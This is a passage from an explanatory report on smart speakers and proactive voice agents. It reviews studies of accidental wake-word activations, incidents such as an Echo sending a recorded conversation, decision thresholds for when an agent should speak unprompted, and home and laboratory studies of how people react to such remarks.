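Schönherr and colleagues attribute the generally low dinner-party counts to the smaller number of words spoken. Per hour, "Alexa" had about eight times as many accidental triggers from the other recordings as from the dinner parties, but Google's speaker had about five times as many from the dinner parties as from the other recordings. The dinner-party counts are small, so some of this may be chance, but they are still a reason not to treat a rate measured with television as an upper limit for conversation.

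The two studies also differ on which devices misactivate most. Dubois and colleagues list "Alexa" among the wake words with fewer misactivations and "Echo", on the older Echo Dot, among those with the most. Schönherr and colleagues found "Alexa" the most error-prone of Amazon's four wake words and "Echo" the least. The HomePod misactivated 51 times in 134 hours in one study and 9 times in 312 hours in the other.

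Different counting rules probably explain part of the HomePod's difference. Schönherr and colleagues dropped triggers they could not reproduce and those set off by a word related to the wake word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa". Dubois and colleagues kept both kinds. Yet the Invoke did worse under the stricter rules, so the choice of recordings and the software version must matter too. It would be hard to advise Ruth to change her wake word on this evidence.

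The number of accidental triggers also varied by language. When Schönherr and colleagues played the same episodes of *Modern Family* in English and German, to devices set to each language, the wake word "Computer" had nine accidental triggers in English and one in German. Devices set to German tended to mistake "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") for "Amazon". The researchers found no notable difference between men's and women's voices. Six hours of environmental noise woke none of the speakers, although a ringing phone and a car horn in television episodes each woke an Echo.

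### What is known about current devices

Current misactivation rates are not publicly known. There are a few later studies, but none gives a rate for the assistants now in homes.

Consumer Reports' *Measuring and Protecting Consumer IoT Privacy at Scale* describes a follow-up by the American half of the Dubois team, using several copies of each device and hundreds of hours of new audio. Speakers from every maker tested still recorded when they should not, but "much less" than a year earlier. The account gives no figures, but if the drop was as large as that wording implies, the 2019 rates were out of date soon after they appeared.

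*Privacy Implications of Smart Speaker Inadvertent Activations* (2025) describes a test in which researchers played 120 hours of video to Apple, Google and Amazon speakers and watched for spikes in network traffic with Wireshark, a program that records what devices send. Its summary reports "frequent false activations" but gives no rate, device models or repeat runs. Traffic alone is also an unreliable sign of activation. When Dubois and colleagues compared a HomePod's traffic with its lights, the two hardly ever agreed, because background traffic could peak higher than traffic from a real request.

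The most informative recent data come from *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), which studied a German-language smartwatch voice assistant for older and chronically ill people, using six months of records from more than 500 users in 2024 and 2025. The assistant failed to understand 6–7% of requests. Of 3,030 different utterances that it failed to understand, about 71% were not meant for it, and many were longer stretches of background speech. These figures suggest that about one "request" in twenty was an accident. That is only a rough guess, because the researchers had removed duplicates and because speech that the assistant mistook for a valid command would not appear in the data.

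The watch has no wake word, so its rate of mistaken activation is a poor guide to a kitchen speaker's. Its microphone opens when the wearer touches the screen or when the assistant speaks, for instance to remind someone to drink. If any agent listens for a reply after every unprompted remark, each remark is another chance for it to mistake conversation for a request.

Amazon acknowledges "false wakes" and describes its efforts to prevent them, but neither Amazon nor Google says how often they happen. Amazon also turns on follow-up listening when a customer joins Alexa+, so even a perfect measurement of wake-word errors would miss some of the accidental responses in those homes.

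If Ruth lets Amazon save her recordings, her account history includes the audio from false wakes, so she could make a partial count of them. She could also play back what Petra had said. Anyone else in the kitchen would have to ask Ruth for the recordings.

### After the device wakes

After most misactivations, the device probably just lights up and sends a few seconds of audio to a server. Occasionally it also speaks or acts, and these cases show which later safeguards can fail.

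In May 2018, a couple in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Echo had recorded a conversation and sent it to one of their contacts, an employee. According to Amazon's explanation, published by KPBS (2018), the Echo misheard a background word as "Alexa" and the conversation that followed as a "send message" request. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched something the couple said to a name in their contact list. It then asked whether it had the right person, and interpreted more of their conversation as a yes. The couple had Amazon devices in every room, controlling the heating, lights and security. According to DW, they unplugged the devices and contacted Amazon.

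The first mistake made the next three more likely, because the Echo was then listening for a command, then a name, then a yes, while the couple kept talking. Four unrelated mistakes in a row would be extremely unlikely. By Amazon's account, the device asked two questions aloud, and the couple evidently noticed neither. Asking for confirmation is a weak safeguard when a device cannot tell an answer from unrelated conversation. An agent that asks whether to turn the oven off could make the same mistake if it picks up Owen saying "yes" to Nell.

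Two months earlier, Echo owners had reported that their devices were laughing for no apparent reason. Amazon told Fortune (2018) that in rare cases Alexa mistakenly heard "Alexa, laugh". By that account, the devices were responding to a command nobody had given. Amazon disabled the phrase and replaced it with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which is longer and so less likely to be heard by mistake. It also made Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing. This reply tells people in the room what request the device detected, though it cannot prevent an error.

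The explanation may not cover every case. Language Log's *Alexa laughs* quotes a user who heard no chime before the laugh, and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon confirms Alexa is randomly laughing at Echo users* (2018) notes that Amazon had not addressed reports of Alexa laughing without any voice prompt. The missing chime is weak evidence, however, because Amazon promises only a visual or audible signal when the device is recording, and a light is easy to miss in a dark bedroom.

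A speaker can also wake when someone says the real wake word in a broadcast, but both of the main studies left such cases out of their misactivation counts. In 96 hours of American television news, Schönherr and colleagues counted 62 spoken uses of "Amazon", compared with 12 accidental triggers for that wake word. Thirteen of the 62 referred to fires in the Amazon rainforest and the rest to the company. A family that watches the news may therefore have far more unwanted activations than the published rates suggest. Amazon does count somebody saying "Alexa" on the radio or television as a false wake.

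A newer kind of misfire involves the assistant's own voice. *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a video from September in which Gemini Live invites the user to talk and then appears to treat its own words as the reply. It keeps answering itself and listening again for about a minute, according to the user, and then crashes. Another user reported that Gemini heard its own confirmation of a timer and set the same timer again. Google acknowledged that Live Mode was interrupting itself on some devices and began releasing improvements, but did not explain the cause. An experiment that counts how often a silent speaker wakes to television would not detect this fault.

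TechRadar reported another case, in which a user complained that Alexa+ had switched on a lamp without a request and that the activity log showed no command. The cause could have been a misheard remark, a forgotten automation, or a guess by Alexa+ about the household's habits. A single anecdote can't show how common such events are. Without a record of why the lamp came on, neither the user nor Amazon's support staff would know whether to adjust the wake word or turn off a feature.

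### The people who hear the recordings

An accidental recording can also reach strangers. According to Schönherr and colleagues, the press revealed in the summer of 2019 that makers' employees were listening to recordings from voice assistants to transcribe and label them. Dubois and colleagues add that several companies had given this work to outside contractors, and that some recordings contained private and intimate moments. Once a device had mistaken a sound for its wake word, the rest of the process worked as the companies had designed it. The device uploaded what followed, the company stored it with the real requests, and a reviewer received it as part of a sample. After the public outcry, many companies paused their review programmes. A later section covers the lawsuits some customers brought over accidental recordings.

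The companies had people review recordings because a speech recogniser learns from examples that people have corrected, an explanation Amazon still gives. A reviewer might notice that Alexa heard "Boston" when the customer asked about the weather in Austin. Accidental recordings also help, because a system needs correctly labelled examples of them to learn to ignore them.

Amazon states in its May 2026 FAQ that people still review "an extremely small sample" of interactions with Alexa, but it gives no number. Customers can restrict the use of their recordings or choose not to save them. If they choose not to save them, Amazon deletes the audio after processing a request but keeps the transcript for 30 days. WashU's *How Alexa is listening* reports that Amazon used to let owners of three older Echo models have their voice commands processed on the device, but now sends all commands to its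 servers. In Ruth's kitchen, Ruth makes the remaining choices, even when an accidental recording is of Petra's voice.

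## How an agent can decide whether to speak

An intervention gate has to estimate whether the people in a room would want to hear a remark. Designers worked on this problem for office software, with one person at a screen, long before smart speakers existed.

### The cost of an unwanted remark

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on that probability, it opened the calendar, asked a question or did nothing. Horvitz assigned values to acting and not acting, both when the user wanted help and when they didn't, and had the program choose whichever was worth more on average.

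For a voice agent, let *p* be the probability that a remark is wanted. *B* is the gain from a wanted remark and *C* the cost of an unwanted one, both compared with silence. The agent should speak if the expected gain is larger than the expected cost, which gives a threshold *p*\*:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

*p* > *p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Horvitz kept the four values separate and drew the threshold as the point where two lines cross. The shorter form follows from his equations.

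Suppose an unwanted traffic report does Ruth 2 units of harm (*C* = 2) and a wanted one does her 3 units of good. Then *p*\* is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, and the agent should speak if it is more than 40% sure that she wants the report. If Owen and Petra are at the table too, an unwanted report interrupts three people, so *C* rises to 6 and *p*\* rises to 6 / (6 + 3), or about 0.67.

Even this calculation is too favorable to speaking, because it assumes that Owen and Petra mind the interruption only when Ruth does. They probably lose track of the conversation either way. If that harms each of them by 2, a report that Ruth wants benefits her by 3 and harms the others by a total of 4, so the agent should send it to her phone instead of saying it aloud, even if it is certain she wants it. A smoke warning would still easily justify speaking, because *B* is much larger.

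The values also change from minute to minute. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted interruption is more harmful when someone is deep in another task, which raises the threshold. The threshold falls when someone is in a hurry, because going without help is then worse. LookOut let its users set the values. In a kitchen, Ruth can judge how disruptive an interruption is for her, but she would have to guess for Petra.

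### Asking first, or waiting

In Horvitz's scheme, the program can ask the user first, as well as act or do nothing. Asking usually does less harm than acting if the user doesn't want the action, but it gains less if the user does, because someone has to answer. The scheme therefore sets two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts without asking above the upper one.

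Suppose the oven is still on at ten. Turning it off is worth 5 if everyone has finished with it and −5 if Owen's biscuits are inside, while asking is worth 3 if the oven should go off and −1 if it shouldn't. The agent should then ask once it is more than 25% sure that the oven should go off, and turn it off without asking above 67%. But if an unnecessary question interrupts three people and is therefore worth −3, both thresholds move to 50%, so the agent stays silent below that level and turns the oven off above it, without ever asking. A household that finds spoken questions annoying could therefore end up with an agent that acts without asking, which is surely not what it wanted. Asking with a light or a phone message would interrupt people less, so asking would still be the best choice when the agent is unsure.

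The agent can also wait. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review of methods for agents that offer help unasked, treats waiting as valuable because it keeps the other choices open. A traffic report will be just as useful after someone finishes telling a story, but a warning about a burning pan will not. Horvitz built a simple version of this into LookOut after measuring how long people read a message before they were ready to open the calendar. Longer messages took longer to read, up to a point, so the program waited longer before offering help with them.

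### Why a good detector can still be a nuisance

Most moments at home call for no remark, so a detector of moments when an assistant should speak is much less useful than its error rates suggest. Suppose a remark would be wanted at 20 of 1,000 moments, and the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The assistant will speak at 18 of the 20 moments and at 49 of the other 980, so only 18 of its 67 remarks, or about 27%, will be wanted.

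This is below both thresholds for the traffic report, so an agent that never spoke would do better. With only Ruth in the room, the 18 wanted remarks add 54 to the total and the 49 unwanted ones subtract 98. With three people to interrupt, the unwanted remarks subtract 294.

Catching all 20 good moments would raise the share of wanted remarks only to 29%, so the agent needs fewer misfires. At the original catch rate, if Ruth is alone, speaking would be worthwhile only if the detector misfired on less than 2.8% of the other moments. If three people are listening, that limit falls to about 0.9%.

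If a detector gives a graded score, the assistant could be set to speak only when that score is very high. This works only if the scores are reliable.

### When confidence scores are wrong

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, split Horvitz's single probability in two. One is the probability *n* that the person needs help, and the other is the probability *a* that the person would accept an offer. In the notation used above, the agent speaks if

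*a* ≥ *C* / (*C* + *nB*)

With *C* = 2 and *B* = 3, if the agent is certain that Ruth needs help, it must be 40% confident that she would accept it before intervening. If it is only 50% sure that she needs help, it must be 57% confident that she would accept. The rule treats need and acceptance separately because people often accept help that came at a bad time. When the researchers left need out of the rule, 62.5% of the system's interventions were false alarms, compared with 23% under the complete rule.

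The test of the system used 233 recorded sequences of events from coding, writing and daily life. General-purpose models from 2024 that are now old, such as GPT-4o, were wrong in more than half of their interventions when given only instructions. A vote of three language models determined the correct answers, and the result matched human volunteers' judgments on 89% of a sample.

A gate that weighs the harm of mistakes such as needless interruptions needs calibrated scores, meaning that people do want help in about 70% of the cases that score 0.7. In a side experiment, Fu and colleagues took a model with uncalibrated scores and compared a threshold derived from that harm with a plain cut-off of 0.5. The plain cut-off caught 92% of the moments that called for help, while the harm-based threshold caught 39% and produced a larger share of false alarms. Once the researchers had trained and calibrated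 the model, the harm-based threshold outperformed the plain cut-off.

The system reasoned at length only when its first estimate was close to the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases. The extra reasoning reduced the share of false alarms from 29% to 21% and added about 20 milliseconds to the slowest responses.

### Jarvis, a gate for meetings

*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, October 2026) describes a voice agent for video meetings that decides whether to speak based on whether somebody has misstated, or failed to find, a fact in the document under discussion. This question has a checkable answer, and it replaces estimates of whether people would welcome a remark or what an interruption is worth.

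Jarvis receives the document before the meeting and splits it into numbered sentences. Each time somebody speaks, a language model called the monitor classifies the state of the discussion. Three of the classifications mean that the discussion needs help: somebody has contradicted the document, the discussion lacks a fact that the document contains, or somebody has wrongly attributed a claim to the document. The other three are that the discussion is on track, that it is off topic, and that the document doesn't answer the question. When the discussion needs help, the monitor also identifies the disputed point and lists the numbers of up to three sentences that settle it.

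Meanwhile, the same language model checks whether the participants have already corrected any earlier problem. Ordinary code then verifies the model's answer by looking for the right fact in the last three turns, and any numbers must match exactly.

The gate is also ordinary code. It keeps a list of open problems and lets Jarvis speak only after the monitor has flagged the same problem twice without anyone correcting it. It also blocks a problem for six turns after Jarvis or a participant has dealt with it. When the gate opens, the language model writes the remark, which must cite a sentence from the document. Corrections can be no longer than 25 words. If the model can't produce a valid citation, Jarvis stays silent.

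Jarvis waits until nobody has talked for two seconds before making an approved remark, and stops if someone talks over it for half a second. It then starts the remark over if it had spoken for less than two seconds, picks up from the interrupted sentence if it had spoken for between two and five, and drops the rest if it had spoken for longer. In another mode, Jarvis raises a hand on the screen and speaks only when someone says "go ahead, agent" or something similar. The hand goes down after a minute.

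Waiting for a second detection still involves a judgement about how large *C* and *B* are, even though nobody assigned a value to either. Horvitz made this point about any threshold that a designer or user picks directly.

### How well Jarvis judged its moments

Oh and colleagues first tested the gate on artificial conversations. Language models played two researchers discussing one of 180 scientific papers, with 24 planted events for each paper. The speakers corrected half of the planted errors themselves and correctly answered some of each other's questions. Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of the cases that the speakers had resolved. It stepped in for 91% of the information gaps and 77% of the uncorrected errors. When it stepped in, it was at least partly right at least 95% of the time.

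Without the wait and the check for corrections, Jarvis spoke before speakers could correct themselves in 80% of the cases where they would have done so. Most of the errors Jarvis missed were facts from a different paper. These are harder to catch than a changed number because the monitor has to detect that something is absent from the document.

The next test used live meetings with 23 people in groups of two or three. A researcher led each session and made mistakes from a prepared list. Jarvis responded to 62% of these mistakes, a smaller share than in the artificial conversations, though participants corrected another 12% first. It did about as well on the 32 accidental errors. Of its 164 interventions, 148 matched the paper, 15 were partly right, and one was wrong but never reached the participants.

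Ten people preferred Jarvis to enter the conversation with the raised hand, five preferred it to speak directly, and eight said that it depended. Participants also rated the raised hand as less intrusive, but every group tried direct speech first, so some of the difference may come from getting used to the agent. When the researchers made Jarvis quicker or slower to step in, the ratings showed no clear preference.

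Raising a hand can delay a remark too long. People usually gave permission within seconds, but one wait in ten lasted more than 50 seconds, and nine remarks expired. Ten times in the study, a participant supplied the fact before Jarvis could say it, only once when Jarvis was speaking directly. Such a delay is harmless for a correction about a scientific paper, but raising a hand would be a poor way to warn someone about a smoking pan.

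### From the meeting to the kitchen

When people talk at Ruth's table, the agent has no document to check their claims against. It can use sensors and calendars to check some claims, such as whether the oven is on. But Ruth's calendar may be out of date, and the agent has no source for whether she told Owen that Petra was coming on Friday. The facts may also not matter. If Owen says that the drive to the coast took six hours and the car's records show four and a half, he is telling a story, and a correction would only embarrass him. One of the meeting participants found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected repeatedly, even about a paper that the group had met to discuss.

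Much of what a household agent might say isn't a correction. Whether to mention the early drive depends on what Ruth wants to hear this evening, and Jarvis is designed to avoid such questions. When Oh and colleagues asked people where they would not want such an agent, six of the answers were about private conversations with family and friends.

Speech is also harder to process in a kitchen than in a video meeting. In a meeting, each participant's voice usually arrives separately, so Jarvis can tell who is speaking and whether everyone has stopped. A kitchen speaker picks up overlapping voices, and Oh and colleagues expect separating them to be the main technical obstacle. The raised hand is also easy to see when everyone is looking at the same screen. The nearest equivalent on a smart speaker is a coloured light, which people miss if they have their backs to the counter.

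### What full-duplex models add

Jarvis relies on two seconds of silence because its language model works on finished turns. Ordinary voice assistants also wait for the end of an utterance, which is called half-duplex. A full-duplex model receives sound in short slices while it is talking, tracks both sides of the conversation, and chooses at each slice whether to speak or stay quiet.

In *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a small controller to decide whether and when to speak, and a larger speech model to supply the words. They argue that a single model trained to do both has to trade quick timing against good answers. The controller can take a turn when the other person finishes, interrupt, make a brief sound such as "mm-hm", stop when interrupted, or do nothing.

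The system was trained on about 3,000 hours of recorded conversation, with a label for every 40 milliseconds. Nearly all of it was between real people, face to face or on the telephone. The researchers used patterns in these conversations to define five styles of turn-taking, from patient to assertive, so a user who dislikes interruptions can have the patient one.

This improves on counting seconds of silence, because the controller can learn from tone and rhythm whether somebody has finished or is only pausing for breath. It could help an agent avoid interrupting Petra mid-sentence. But even the patient style takes a turn when the other person stops, which makes sense in a conversation between two parties. At a dinner table, it would make the agent reply to remarks that people had made to each other.

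An agent that knows when it can speak without interrupting may still have nothing useful to say. The controller works from the last 20 seconds of sound, which may show that Petra has paused but can't show that there is heavy traffic on Ruth's route or that she would like to know. Oh and colleagues make the same distinction to explain why they built a separate gate.

### Testing whether voice models speak too often

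Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *From Reactive to Proactive*, introduced ProVoice-Bench in April to test how well voice models judge when to step in. It contains 1,182 artificial recordings, many accompanied by the contents of an imaginary user's phone, and a sound decision in some of them is to stay silent. There are four tasks:

- **Implicit needs:** The model picks up on a hesitation or a plan that someone mentions, and offers to act on it.
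- **Fact checking:** The model interrupts when somebody contradicts what is on the phone, such as the time of an appointment.
- **Topic monitoring:** The user has asked the model to step in if a certain subject comes up.
- **Sound monitoring:** The user has asked it to respond to a certain sound, such as an alarm.

The two monitoring tasks involve standing instructions, because the user has already chosen when the agent should speak. Only the implicit needs and fact checking tasks test whether it speaks without being asked. The table shows the results over all four tasks. "With reasoning" means that the model worked through the situation in writing before it decided.

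| Model | Moments caught | False triggers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo-Audio | 49% | 26% | 62% |
| Mimo-Audio, with reasoning | 74% | 28% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 62% | 38% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69% | 38% | 65% |
| Qwen3-Omni, with reasoning | 74% | 17% | 79% |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 94% | 87% | 54% |
| Step-Audio-R1, with reasoning | 88% | 29% | 79% |

Without reasoning, Step-Audio-R1 caught nearly every moment that called for a response, but only because it responded to almost everything. Reasoning helped a great deal in fact checking, where it cut the model's false triggers (responses when it should have stayed silent) from 96% to 8%. In sound monitoring, however, reasoning increased false triggers in all three models that Xu and colleagues tested with and without it. Qwen3-Omni's rose from 40% to 68%.

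The benchmark has similar numbers of recordings that do and don't call for a response, which makes the models look more usable than they would be at home. If Qwen3-Omni with reasoning had the same error rates in the earlier example, where 20 of 1,000 moments deserve a remark, it would make about 15 wanted remarks and 166 unwanted ones. The recordings may be trickier than ordinary moments in a kitchen, so the number of unwanted remarks could be lower, but it would have to be much lower for the model to be usable at home.

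On implicit needs, that model triggered falsely on just under 3% of the recordings that called for silence, its lowest rate, but it missed 42% of the needs. The test covered only open models with at most 33 billion parameters, so these scores are a poor guide to the strongest commercial models at the end of 2026.

### A small model trained only to choose moments

A gate trained specifically to decide when to speak can do much better than a general model, at least on the kind of conversation it was trained on. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, October 2026) studies an assistant that offers its user a hint of one to three words, such as a forgotten name, during a pause in conversation. Only 11.96% of the pauses in the paper's data called for a hint.

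The small gate used as a baseline caught 84% of these pauses and wrongly intervened at 3.5% of the others. About 76% of its interventions were well timed. Its F1 score was 0.80, compared with 0.14 for a general-purpose language model given written instructions. Four worked examples raised the language model's score only to 0.19. The ability to follow instructions evidently isn't enough for a model to time these hints well.

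Their own design combines the gate and the hint writer in one model with 16 layers. After the sixth or tenth layer, a small classifier decides whether to speak. If it decides not to, the model stops there; otherwise, the model runs the remaining layers and writes the hint. The combined model matched a pair of separate models of the same size on most measures and took roughly a quarter to two-fifths less time. The time saved matters because the device has to make this decision at every pause, all day.

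Talukder and Haque also gave the system a profile of the user, with facts about their life and past events. Human raters scored the hints 4.0 out of 5 with the profile and 3.2 without it. But giving the profile to the separate gate barely improved its choice of when to speak. Knowing more about Ruth might therefore improve what an agent tells her but not its timing.

The researchers advise designers to set a limit on false alarms and then find the threshold that meets it, separately for each model. A threshold that suits one model can work badly for another. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered a gate's F1 score by 28 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers tightened the limit to allow false alarms in only 1% of the pauses that needed no hint, a larger share of the hints were right, but the system gave fewer right hints in total.

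These results may not apply well outside the test data. Language models wrote the conversations and also decided which pauses called for a hint. On recordings of real meetings, a trained gate was hardly better than a simple method that ignored the words and used only other observable details of the conversation. Real evenings may also contain fewer good moments for a hint. If only 2% of pauses called for one, the comparison gate would be right about one time in three when it decided to speak, even if its error rates stayed the same.

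### Learning preferences from simulated people

People differ in how much initiative they want from an assistant, so the gate that decides whether it speaks should adapt to its household. But the gate would have to learn by making mistakes, and people may switch it off before it has learned enough. Xuan, Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by letting an assistant practise on simulated people (*After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, 2026).

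Researchers took 1,000 fictional adults from a collection based on American census statistics and had a language model, GPT-4.1, write a week's schedule for each. At points in the week, an assistant proposed to do something, and GPT-4.1 answered as that person, saying whether the proposal was welcome and how the assistant should have put it. The researchers used about 100,000 such examples to train a small model that can run on a phone. This model adapts to its real user without retraining. It compares its internal activity for responses the user rejected with its activity for what the user asked for instead, and shifts its later processing towards the preferred kind.

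Xuan and colleagues scored timing by how often the assistant spoke or stayed silent as the simulated person wanted. Training raised this score from 14% to 82%, and adapting to individuals raised it to 88%, though the second gain may have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from the first 100 personas. With 1,000, timing was slightly worse, perhaps because the extra personas mostly repeated preferences already covered.

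More worryingly, the timing score fell from 0.875 to 0.546 when Claude Sonnet 4 played the users instead of GPT-4.1, and to 0.404 when Llama 3.1 did. The assistant had apparently learned more about how GPT-4.1 simulates people than about how people behave. The Llama users also rated the assistant's quality higher than the GPT-4.1 users had, even though it chose the wrong moments more often.

Other comparisons with real people suggest that such leniency is common. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people working through 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent to 31 language models playing the same customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative, volunteered information sooner, rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, and gave higher ratings. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Lost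 in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were least like real users who spoke Indian English or African American Vernacular English.

Customers want something from the agent, but nobody at Ruth's table has asked for anything. The reaction that matters most there is irritation, which simulated people seem to underplay. The 1,000 personas include nobody under 18, so an assistant trained on them would have no practice with anyone like Nell. Each persona also deals with the assistant alone, so the training doesn't cover what to do when Ruth welcomes a remark and Owen doesn't.

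Xuan and colleagues tested their assistant on 34 people, who read short illustrated scenes and chose between two responses. They preferred the personalised response 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That is mildly encouraging, but the participants only read about interruptions, which is very different from experiencing them.

*Proactive Service Agents* reports that the field's evidence comes mostly from constructed examples, replayed recordings and short simulations, and that a better detection score doesn't establish that anyone benefits. The review calls for experiments that measure what an intervention adds compared with silence. In Ruth's kitchen, for example, the agent could withhold a random half of the remarks it was about to make, so researchers could learn whether anyone was worse off without them.

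## When people at home welcome an unprompted remark

A few research teams have put devices in people's bedrooms and living rooms and had them speak without being asked, because simulated users can't show how people react to this. Others have shown people drawings of such moments and asked for their opinions. The devices mostly repeated the same harmless question. The drawings covered many kinds of remark, but the people who judged them weren't being interrupted at home. All of these studies predate Alexa+ and Gemini for Home.

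### A speaker that asks whether it is a good time

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?*, put a home-made speaker in 20 shared rooms in South Korean student dormitories for a week. During hours chosen by the 40 students who lived there, it chimed about every 20 minutes and asked, "Is now a good time to talk?" Each student in the room answered yes or no and said what they were doing. Most of the questions came at random, but one in five came when a camera in the device detected movement, so the team could check whether people are easier to interrupt when they get up or walk about.

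The researchers told the students to imagine that a yes would lead to the offer of a useful service, one that needed a decision and several turns of conversation. No offer followed, so the students were judging the timing of a remark rather than its content. They said yes 53% of the time, but the rate varied greatly with what they were doing.

| Activity | Answers | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Just back from outside | 53 | 98% |
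| Using a phone or the internet | 381 | 92% |
| Resting | 433 | 85% |
| Laundry or cleaning | 66 | 85% |
| Watching videos | 433 | 72% |
| Eating | 101 | 60% |
| Talking face to face | 67 | 40% |
| About to go out | 251 | 37% |
| Playing a video game | 310 | 36% |
| Working or studying | 824 | 21% |
| Getting ready to sleep | 45 | 11% |
| Sleeping | 76 | 4% |

Almost a quarter of the 3,500 answers came from students who were working or studying, and most of those answers were no. Leaving out those answers raises the share of yes answers to 63%. The overall figure therefore depends on how much the students study as well as on how they feel about a talking speaker, so it would be a poor estimate for Ruth's kitchen.

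A schedule that two people share will not fit both of them every day. Each pair of roommates had agreed on when the speaker could ask its question, but the question still often woke people, and 76 answers were about sleep.

Students who were browsing or checking messages on their phones nearly always said they could talk. This is weaker support for a smart speaker talking to them than it seems, because a silent notification would have reached them just as well without disturbing a roommate.

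Students said yes more often when they had just come in (96%) or were moving from one activity to another (82%) than at random moments (51%), and less often when they were leaving (35%). Students who were studying when the question came at a random moment said yes 18% of the time, compared with 73% for those just about to start studying.

In *Be Proactive! The Future of Voice Assistants?*, Cowan and Edwards (2021) recommend to designers the idea of breakpoints, which comes from cognitive science. Breakpoints are moments in a task, such as the end of a paragraph or of a pile of washing-up, when an interruption is less distracting and people find it easier to return to what they were doing. An agent that could detect breakpoints would not need to know much else about the task.

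The low figure for departures is a problem for reminders to lock the door or take an umbrella, which are most useful just as somebody leaves. Students refused because they were in a hurry or would soon be out of earshot, but they were refusing a conversation with several turns. They might well have accepted a five-word reminder that needed no answer, which the study didn't test.

### One person's pause is not everyone's

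Having a roommate in the room made little difference. Students said yes 55% of the time when alone and 50% when the roommate was there. However, the roommates were nearly always doing separate things, such as one studying while the other watched videos. When the pair were doing something together, students said yes in 44% of 98 answers. When the question came at random during a face-to-face conversation, they said yes 26% of the time, though that is only 8 of 31 answers.

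An agent that speaks aloud needs a moment that suits everyone present, which is harder to find than one that suits a single person. Cha and colleagues report that the two roommates gave different answers in 7 of the 49 cases when they were doing something together. Combined with the total number of yes answers, this implies that both said yes in 18 cases (37%) and both said no in 24. With four people at a table, the share of cases in which everyone says yes would presumably be lower.

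One mismatch shows why breakpoints between activities are less useful when people are together. Two roommates were talking when one got up to go to the toilet. That student said it was a bad time for the assistant to speak, but the other, left with nothing to do, said it was a good time. Similarly, if Ruth leaves the dinner table to fetch dessert, a movement sensor may register a change of activity while Petra is still telling Owen a story.

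Students also considered their roommates when they answered. In later interviews, 29 of the 40 said they preferred not to talk to the speaker while their roommate slept, and 11 said the same about when their roommate studied. The others mostly reasoned that their roommates weren't so sensitive. An agent would have to learn this about each pair of roommates, since people differ in which sounds bother them when they sleep.

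A yes in this study means only that the student could have a conversation, which doesn't show that he or she wanted one. In Fu and colleagues' terms, it is closer to a willingness to accept help than to a need for it. An agent that treated the 92% for phone users as the probability that a remark is wanted would talk far too much.

### Three weeks in thirteen homes

*Understanding User Perceptions of Proactive Smart Speakers* (Wei and colleagues, 2021) tested a Google Home, modified to start conversations, in the homes of 13 people for three weeks, longer than the dormitory study. As in the dormitories, the conversations were short questionnaires. A program trained on the results predicted with 71.6% accuracy whether a person would respond. How good that is depends on how often people responded. If they responded 70% of the time, a program that always predicted a response would do almost as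 well.

Participants' self-reported boredom and mood were significantly correlated with how available they felt. The students in the dormitories likewise said they refused when they were tired, ill or not in the mood. This is a problem for designers, because a microphone can detect household sounds, such as a hairdryer, much more easily than boredom.

People are also divided on whether they want an assistant to adjust to their mood. Zargham (2024), in *Expanding Speech Interaction for Domestic Activities*, reports interviews with 15 people who had used home assistants, most of whom owned one. Eight liked the idea, and the rest resisted it. One worried about what would happen if the assistant misjudged their mood, which seems a fair concern if the mistake leads it to speak unprompted.

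In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong When Interacting with Proactive Smart Speakers?*, Wei and colleagues (2022) used audio recordings and device logs to analyse 1,213 exchanges with a proactive smart speaker. The exchanges came from a three-week trial in 13 homes, an average of between four and five a day in each home. Errors were frequent even though the questions were simple. The researchers also examined what people did to get past the errors and how long this took, and concluded that the timing of the device's speech needed improvement.

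Mishearing is worse when the assistant speaks unprompted than when it responds to a request. Someone who has to repeat a request for a timer at least wanted the timer. If the assistant asks a question during dinner and mishears the answer, the person has to spend time correcting it or ending a conversation they didn't start.

### An update every minute and a half

Miksik and colleagues went beyond a single question and had their robot deliver news, email, calendar reminders, weather and traffic. They tested it in a London laboratory furnished like a living room, with 20 paid participants aged 18 to 36. The participants came in pairs of strangers, on three different days. One person in each pair watched film clips or read a story and answered questions about it, and the researchers encouraged the two to chat as if they shared a home. Halfway through, one left the room, so the robot also spoke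 to people who were alone.

Twelve messages arrived in a 20-minute session and 26 in a 40-minute session. In half the sessions, the robot announced each message as soon as it arrived. In the others, it ranked the messages, grouped them, and held back personal ones until the participant was alone.

Participants strongly preferred hearing messages in groups when there were many, but hardly noticed the difference when there were few. Those who heard each message on arrival complained that they couldn't concentrate or barely had time to think. One was annoyed that the robot threw information at them in a random order. Almost everyone disliked hearing personal messages in front of the other participant, and several wanted the robot to ask permission before delivering them.

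Most participants nevertheless liked the general idea, and some were pleased not to have to check their phones. Their enthusiasm deserves some caution because the messages were invented, including a headline that Donald Trump had resigned, so it didn't matter to participants whether they heard them. Participants were also trying a novel robot in a laboratory for about an hour, and the team that built it asked for their opinions.

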